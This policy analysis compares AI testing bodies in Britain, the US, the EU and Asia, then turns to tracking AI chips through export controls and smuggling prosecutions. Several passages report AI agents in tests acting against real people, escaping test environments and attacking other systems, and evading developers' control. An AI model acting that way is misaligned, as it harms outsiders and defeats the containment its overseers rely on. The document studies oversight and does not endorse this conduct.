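An AI agent works through a difficult task in many steps, and each step uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Testers usually limit the tokens per attempt, partly to save money. In 2026 the institute reported that a low limit can cause testers to miss much of what a model can do. In simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and performance showed no sign of levelling off.

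Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the limit:

score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens).

Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore added about the same amount to the score. The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect on costs. It assumes 100 tasks, ten attempts at each, a price of $2 per million tokens, and that every attempt uses its full token allowance.

| Limit per attempt | Tasks solved | Cost of testing one model |
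|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 20% | $2,000 |
| 10 million tokens | 35% | $20,000 |
| 100 million tokens | 50% | $200,000 |

A tester who stopped at the first row would seriously underestimate this model. Each further row adds 15 percentage points and multiplies the cost by ten, so there is no obvious place to stop. An attacker who cares about a single target could also put far more computing into one attempt than a tester could use on each of a thousand attempts.

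The real cost is higher because testers have to repeat the work for each important new model, ideally both with and without its safeguards, and engineers have to read the records to see why an agent failed. If developers release models more often, a flat budget will pay for fewer tests or shallower ones. A smaller institute may do better to test for a few dangers thoroughly than for many superficially.

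### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic made a new model, Mythos 5.1, available only to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

Part of the explanation, Politico reported on 24 September, was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this was existing policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners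 as quickly as possible.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This was 17 days after the first newspaper report, but the institute's difficulties probably lasted longer, because it had already missed Mythos 5.1.

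The American request has some merit, because a government has good reason to fix its own systems before more people can use a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. But Britain has systems to protect too, and under this policy its testers would start later. The institute had the same engineers, budget and computers throughout the dispute, but none of them could make up for not having the model.

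Open-weight models offer a partial fallback because the institute can test them without anyone's permission. These tests would give Britain a rough picture of what closed models had been able to do some months before, which would help it follow trends but come too late to influence those models' release.

### The 2026 testing incident

The institute found another weakness in its own laboratory in July 2026, when it discovered that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people unconnected to the test. It published a report in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the incident was serious but caused no real-world harm.

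The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Removing that access makes a test safer but less realistic, and the agent may look less capable than it is. The institute has to balance these two risks whenever it designs such a test.

Before restarting its tests, the AI Security Institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of both the tests and the computer systems around them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing, though some security work remained, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

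The institute should probably have had real-time monitoring from the start, given what it was testing. It handled the failure better, reporting it, stopping the dangerous work and publishing an account that other testers can learn from. The incident also shows that a testing body needs security engineers and managers who are willing to stop a test, in addition to good AI researchers.

The institute was less open with MPs during this period. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested in July, almost two months earlier. The institute may have been busy with the incident, but a body that asks companies to be transparent should be able to answer Parliament sooner.

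### The warning to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Burnham, who published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They consider it highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They believe, also with much uncertainty, that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

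Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and set out four principles, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People should stay in control of AI. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. And AI should serve the public good.

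Advice from officials rarely reaches a prime minister's public statements within a day, so the institute clearly has influence at the top of government. But its letter was only one cause of the change. Burnham said he had also spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some of them wanted governments to step in. He was also worried about cyberattacks. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

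The four principles are not yet a policy, because they came with no new law, money or deadline. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham will push for major safeguards before Britain hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. An international agreement may well take that long, but Britain could give its own institute a right of access much sooner.

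### Legal powers or a wider remit

British ministers have considered AI legislation for years. Before it was renamed, the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). In a ministerial answer in March 2025, Clark still promised a law on the most powerful systems (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By October, however, when asked about giving the institute binding powers, Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration".

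*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no legal powers to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development. The autumn dispute supports the committee's point about obtaining models. An institute that depends on goodwill can lose access just when a model is worrying enough for someone to restrict it.

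A law might also damage the cooperation the institute already gets from developers. They give it some insight into how they build their models, and let it advise on their safety decisions. Under a legal duty, they might provide exactly what the law required and refer its other questions to their lawyers. Developers could also release their models later in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the United States. And a law would have been only a limited help in September, because the companies would have had to weigh a British penalty against the consequences of defying their own government.

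These arguments are stronger against a power to block releases than against a duty to provide models for testing. Companies could still cooperate beyond the legal minimum, as many do with other regulators, and the duty would mainly affect those that refuse. Parliament could leave penalties to another body, so the institute's researchers would not become enforcement officers. To deal with a dispute like the one in September, Britain would also need an agreement with Washington about when British testers get access.

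The case for a wider remit is weaker. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues convincingly that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain, and that people harmed by AI may have no way to get redress. It describes systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. Someone should investigate these harms, but the institute is poorly placed to do it. Whether a profiling system treats prisoners fairly depends on the prison's data and on what staff do with the results, and engineers who specialise in frontier models have no particular advantage in assessing either.

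## Do government AI testers need legal powers and independence?

Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled staff and steady funding, but no legal right to access models. America's testing centre also lacks this right, and has much less money and less say over what it publishes. The European Union's AI Office has been able to demand access to models and fine developers since August 2026, but its pay makes it hard to hire engineers to test the models.

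### America's testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST, the standards agency that also housed the CHIPS office. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and, with its British counterpart, tested models from both companies before release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the centre studies only superhuman machines.

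The centre's official tasks mix testing with promotion. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also the industry's main contact in government, and it represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The conflict between these tasks is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, since the centre neither licenses AI models nor funds their development. But its staff might still hesitate to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

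By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could measure what a model could do without first having to get around its refusals. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for tests in classified settings. The number of evaluations is hard to interpret, though, because an evaluation can be a day of standard questions or weeks of expert work.

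Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. Sara Meyers of the CHIPS office used a figure of $250,000 per person per year for another Commerce programme. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press says it has eight times the funding, which fits the published budgets better, since the British institute's £66 million is more than $80 million.

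The centre's budget is small, but not because of open hostility. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). OpenAI has also asked for the centre to get more resources.

### Short-lived directors and missing reports

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and lasted four days. The Associated Press says the government fired him, while MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a report that officials asked Burns to resign. Transformer says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

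His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce Department official said the appointment was always temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the centre still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST. Engineers can run tests without a permanent director, but an acting director with another large job is poorly placed to argue with the White House about money or publication.

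The argument about publication began in June. An executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also called for a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, down from a reported 90 days in an earlier draft. The Commerce Department, which had been running such tests for almost two years, had only a consulting role in the design, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

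About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. According to the Journal's account, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials thought the order gave the centre's existing work to a new group. The centre expected to keep testing models internally.

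The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press later wrote that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that appeared a week after the Journal's report, and an item on the next version. It also lists a joint exercise with Britain, advice on handling incidents during AI training, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. However, both of the new models named are Chinese, and the public still cannot see what the centre found in the unreleased American models.

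Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He pointed out that the centre's research had exposed serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American companies avoid unsafe software (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The same argument applies to American models, and the centre could at least publish a summary of which model it tested, for which dangers, and whether the developer fixed what it found.

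The administration has kept even the rules of its testing scheme secret. Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government. The White House cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government may have good reasons to classify the test questions, but it is much harder to see why it should hide which companies take part or what happens when a model does badly.

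### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, gives no example of a changed finding. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

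Closeness to political leaders is not necessarily bad. Britain's institute is part of a government department, and its directors wrote directly to the prime minister when they were worried about the pace of AI development. The prime minister published their letter the next day, and the institute regularly publishes research. If a minister suppressed one of its findings, outsiders would have some chance of noticing. In the United States, the White House is promoting AI, negotiating with its developers and deciding what the testers may publish, so outsiders would be much less likely to notice.

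Another problem with missing public evidence arose in June, when the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut them off. A Wall Street Journal reporter said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that this was the first known case of its kind. The order relied on export control powers. It came a day after Amazon's chief executive told officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Digital Health Insights.

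Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. A growing number of security experts and lawmakers also thought the evidence too weak to justify withdrawing a model with hundreds of millions of users. The government may have been right, but outsiders had to choose between trusting a company with a product to sell and trusting officials who had shown little of their evidence. A published assessment from a trusted tester would have helped settle the dispute.

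The American government can stop a model without any law on AI testing, but it has no public procedure for deciding when to do so. The June executive order did not create one, because it authorises no mandatory licence or approval before release, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains. The order also lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered", and sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

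### Would a law make the centre more secure?

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, Roll Call reports.

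Even $20 million would not be certain, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to provide the money separately. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish, but the Commerce Department cancelled the award for the CHIPS research programme's national centre even though the law required that centre.

Congress may also struggle to protect a testing body from the president. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court cases have weakened independent agencies. After *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire the members of independent commissions. Partly for this reason, the Federation proposes a clearinghouse for private auditors, who would not work for the president.

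A duty to publish may be a better protection than job security for the director. Congress could require the centre to release a summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days, and to give the full version to the relevant committees. A president could still appoint a compliant director, but that director would have to break the law or sign a misleading summary.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after several reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies.

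The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed some in early December at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
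| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

These promises are better than most in national AI strategies, because each specifies who must act and by when. Journalists could check in January whether all six companies have hired an auditor. But hiring an auditor is easy, and the audits have no deadline. The companies also choose their own auditors and set their own minimum standards, so an auditor who wants to keep a client will find it hard to report that the standards are too low.

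Nobody outside the companies has a clear role under the accord. When the Associated Press wrote about it in November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The testing centre would be an obvious choice to do this, since it already has agreements with several of the companies, but it would need more people. Until someone has the job of checking compliance and can publish the findings, most of the accord is a symbolic commitment, even if some companies take it seriously.

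### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which enforces them for the Commission, can begin by asking a developer for documents. If the documents do not settle the matter, or if the Office suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer then has to provide access, which can include the source code.

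If the evaluation finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer for breaking the rules, for withholding information or for refusing access. The largest fine is

max(3% of worldwide annual turnover, €15 million).

The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. Unlike Boeing's settlement with the FAA, a fine of that size would be hard to treat as an ordinary cost.

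The AI Office probably cannot demand an unreleased model, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This is a large gap, since Britain's institute does some of its most useful work before release. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply with the Act, but this should matter much less because they replace their models so often.

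A voluntary code of practice partly fills the first gap. Developers that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's development and to send the AI Office a report by the time they release the model. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act, so the code only gives companies some choice over how to show that they comply.

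The AI Office's main weakness is staffing. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but that figure included lawyers, policy specialists, administrators, and teams that fund AI research and encourage its use. The number who can design a test for a frontier model must be considerably smaller. Hiring more of them is hard because the Office pays far less than AI companies and has no special hiring scheme like the one Britain's civil service regulator agreed to.

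The AI Office has turned to contractors to make up for this. In 2025 it sought bids for about €9 million of technical help over three years, covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. That is about €3 million a year, a small fraction of the British institute's budget. Contractors can start sooner than permanent staff, but they take much of what they learn with them when they leave, as did the engineers that companies lent to SEMATECH. Contractors may also want work from the developers they test. The Office will need enough experts of its own to judge the quality of the contractors' tests.

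The first real use of the new powers may come from accidents in the companies' own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other systems. In October 2026, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission's strong powers over a model on sale are much weaker while the same model is in the laboratory, where it may be least controlled.

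The AI Office is not independent of politics either. It is part of the Commission, which is trying to raise €200 billion for European AI and negotiates trade with the United States. Withdrawing an American model could start a trade dispute, and acting against a European one could hurt a company the Commission wants to succeed. The Office has some protection because companies can challenge its decisions in court, where it would have to defend its evidence. A panel of outside scientists can also formally warn it about particular models, and those warnings would be awkward to ignore.

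### Asian testing bodies

Japan and South Korea both started institutes in 2024. Japan's is attached to a public technology agency and cannot compel developers to do anything. It has published guides to evaluating and attacking models, and has joined international tests of open-weight models. Japan's AI law of 2025 lets the government investigate problems and give advice, but sets no fines. South Korea's institute belongs to ETRI, the public laboratory that managed the country's 4M DRAM programme, and has also joined the international tests. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks themselves, and lets the science ministry investigate violations. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

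In 2024, Singapore chose a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. It has no power to compel developers, but it has published more results than most bodies of its size. For example, in late 2024 Singapore's media regulator had people from nine Asian countries test four models, including Anthropic's Claude, for cultural bias, and published the findings. In January 2025, India announced that its institute would be a network of universities and other research bodies. It has mainly funded projects on subjects such as bias and deepfakes, has no powers over developers, and is not known to have tested an unreleased frontier model.

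China's government has the strongest power to compel companies and uses it mostly to control content. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern politics, discrimination and other unwanted content, so a model could pass and still be able to help with a cyberattack. The Chinese body that deals with foreign safety institutes is an association of research organisations and has no power to compel companies. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities in 2025, but it also builds its own models.

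### What the international network has produced

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China and India were not founding members. The network cannot require anyone to provide a model, so its joint tests have mostly used models that anyone can download.

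American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1. Small differences in method, such as the wording of a question, could noticeably change the results. A second exercise covered two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Cantonese. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the grading done by AI models. A third, in 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak private information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

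These results are modest but useful. A small institute could not easily have tested ten languages alone, and two governments that use different methods may disagree about a model without knowing why. The network has also published a list of good practices and open questions for measuring AI. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work quite accurately. The network has improved how governments test models, but it cannot give its members access to them.

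### How the bodies compare

| | Began | Power to obtain models | Staff or money | Who controls it | Published model tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2023 | None | Up to $10 million (2026) | Commerce Department, with informal White House reporting (November 2026) | Chinese models in 2026; findings on unreleased American ones kept private |
| Britain | 2023 | None | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year (2026) | Science department | Regular research; first trends report in December 2025 |
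| EU | 2024 | Yes, since 2 August 2026, for models on the market | Over 125 staff of all kinds (2025) | European Commission | No enforcement decision by early December 2026 |
| Japan | 2024 | None | A small public institute | Several ministries | Joint tests (2024–25) |
| South Korea | 2024 | The ministry can investigate, since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned (2024) | Science ministry, through ETRI | Joint tests (2024–25) |
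| Singapore | 2024 | None | A university research centre | University, with state funding | Joint tests and a bias exercise (2024–25) |
| India | 2025 | None | A network of research bodies | Technology ministry | No known frontier tests |
| China | 2023 (registration rules) | Yes, for many public services | Spread across regulators and laboratories | Internet regulator | Mainly from laboratories (2025) |

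No body in the table combines strong powers, many engineers and freedom from political control. Britain comes closest to working capacity, although it has no legal powers. This suggests that a government should not wait for a law before hiring testers. Britain's experience is much weaker evidence that laws are unnecessary, because it has depended on companies and the US government for access, and temporarily lost some of that access in autumn 2026.

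### Candour against certainty

The best argument for voluntary access is that testers need the developer's help as well as its models. A model's test results depend on the tools it has, how long it works and the wording of its instructions, and the developer's engineers usually know most about these. They can also tell testers about a more capable version still in training, which an official might not know to ask for. Companies may share this information more freely with a research partner than with someone collecting evidence for a fine.

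There is some evidence of this candour. Developers have given American testers models without safeguards, although no law required it. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their safeguards after tests by government bodies. But nobody has compared this with how the same companies behave under a legal duty, because the EU's powers are only a few months old.

A simple calculation shows how much candour would have to be worth. Suppose testers with a developer's willing help find 90 percent of the dangerous models they examine, while testers who rely on a legal order find 70 percent. If the order always gets them the model, voluntary access is better only when

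a × 0.9 > 0.7,

where a is the share of dangerous models that developers hand over voluntarily. The break-even point is about 78 percent.

A developer's average rate of cooperation is a poor guide to whether testers will get access to a dangerous model. A company that shares 19 of its 20 models has a 95 percent rate, but if the one it withholds is the only dangerous one, the testers will miss every danger. Developers and governments also have the strongest reasons to restrict a model when it is unusually capable, as happened when Britain's institute missed its early test of Mythos 5.1. Voluntary access is therefore likely to fail when testing matters most, even if it usually works well.

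Developers in the United States also cooperate under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. The government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose, and later ordered it to restrict two models. Developers will remember this when they decide whether to share their next models. Informal threats can secure cooperation, but companies cannot predict them or easily appeal, and officials can use them for aims unrelated to safety. A published duty with a fixed penalty would be fairer to developers and limit what officials could demand.

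Compulsion has drawbacks besides lost candour. A tester with too few engineers may not notice what a developer has left out of a technically correct reply. A badly drafted duty could also require hundreds of pages of paperwork from which the government learns very little about the model. These are good reasons to keep the legal duty narrow. A law could require developers of the most capable models to provide versions without safeguards for testing some weeks before release, along with enough computing time to test them properly.

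If a separate regulator handles refusals and fines, the testers will need the right to publish a summary of their findings when the regulator does nothing about them. Without that right, a government could force companies to reveal a danger and then hide it from the public.

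## Can governments track who holds large amounts of AI computing power?

Governments can only partly track who holds large amounts of AI computing power. American officials can usually find out who first bought a large batch of AI chips, but they may lose track once the buyer resells the chips or rents them out. No government has announced a full register of who holds them. Tracking matters because a government cannot ask to test a model it does not know about. Developers can keep a training run secret, and code and data are easy to copy and move, but chips are much harder to hide.

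*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to oversee than other ingredients of AI. Officials can count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and very few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones using machines that only ASML sells. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common model from 2023 onwards, would cost about $300 million at $30,000 each. They would draw roughly 13 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes, so their owner needs a large building and a power contract.

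This concentration gives a few countries most of the control. The United States can block sales of AI chips almost anywhere because the chips depend on American technology. Most other governments can inspect only the chips on their own territory.

### From chips to training runs

A simple formula connects a model to the chips that trained it. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

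C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

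6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is above 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but below California's threshold of 10^26.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations is more realistic. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach the EU threshold in

10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

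or about 29 days. The whole run would take about 104 days. A university with 100 such chips would need almost eight years just to reach the threshold, so officials can safely ignore most owners of AI chips and concentrate on the few with thousands.

### Reporting thresholds

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer calculates the total itself. The AI Office can check the calculation and impose fines, but it may not notice a company that never notifies the Commission.

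The EU could also use its energy rules, which require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s, to report their energy use and capacity every year. These reports do not show who rents the machines, but comparing them with developers' notifications would be a cheap way to find unexplained large sites.

California's law requires large developers whose training runs exceed its computing threshold to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company that can afford a training run that large. Developers don't have to tell the state when they start such a run.

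The US briefly had a broader rule. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second (about 100,000 H100s). The second requirement was unusual because it applied to anyone who held the chips, regardless of what they used them for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made it a permanent regulation.

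### Export controls

The strongest tool is American export control, which requires companies to get a licence before they export certain goods. The exporter collects information about the buyer and its plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences with other departments and investigates violations. It can fine companies or cut them off from American technology, and the Justice Department can prosecute them.

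The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, and a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although most sales to American companies there need only a report.

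"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the rate used above, 760 chips would take just over a year to reach the EU's training threshold. The American rule is therefore strict enough to stop a customer from training a large model quickly in one place. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a customer that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres might stay within it. The customer would struggle to train one large model across those data centres but could run many copies of an existing one.

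Companies have struggled to work out what was legal before the new rule. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to buy advanced AI chips, and officials then disagreed about whether a loophole had ever existed. Morrison Foerster also call some of the November rule's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable. These doubts make it harder to punish anyone for those deals.

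The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have to enforce a rule that it says others wrote. Its official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS's licensing officers and agents know best how companies evade controls, but it isn't clear how much influence they had on the rule.

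### Smuggling and prosecutions

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal, then send them on to China. In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. If 140,000 chips as fast as the H100 were in one place, they could reach the EU threshold in about two days, but they are probably scattered among many buyers.

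Prosecutors have become more active. In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) count 17 defendants in six investigations since Trump returned to office, with the alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In one case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in 2025 after he and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. These cases show that the government can punish smugglers, but not what share it catches. Prosecution also usually comes too late to recover the chips.

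Singapore is pursuing its own cases and has charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server holds eight chips, as AI servers often do, there would be more than 7,300 chips, enough to reach the EU threshold in about 40 days.

The joint statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) reports unproven suspicions that the company is a front for the Chinese government. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in person that month with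 help from Singapore. The Justice Department later took the lead in the investigation.

Accounts differ on what happened to Commerce's inquiry into Megaspeed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after the lawyer intervened. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, says Commerce suspended it because the Justice Department asked for the case. She also accuses Commerce of delaying restrictions despite warnings from other agencies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports her criticism and Megaspeed's reply that it cooperated with the inspections.

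Both explanations for the pause could be partly true, and criminal investigators often have good reasons to ask another agency to wait. But 17 months after the inspection, the two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed, and the only restriction they mentioned was Nvidia's decision to stop selling to it. BIS had the information and legal authority to investigate, but Nvidia acted faster, even though it would lose sales.

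### A small bureau with a large job

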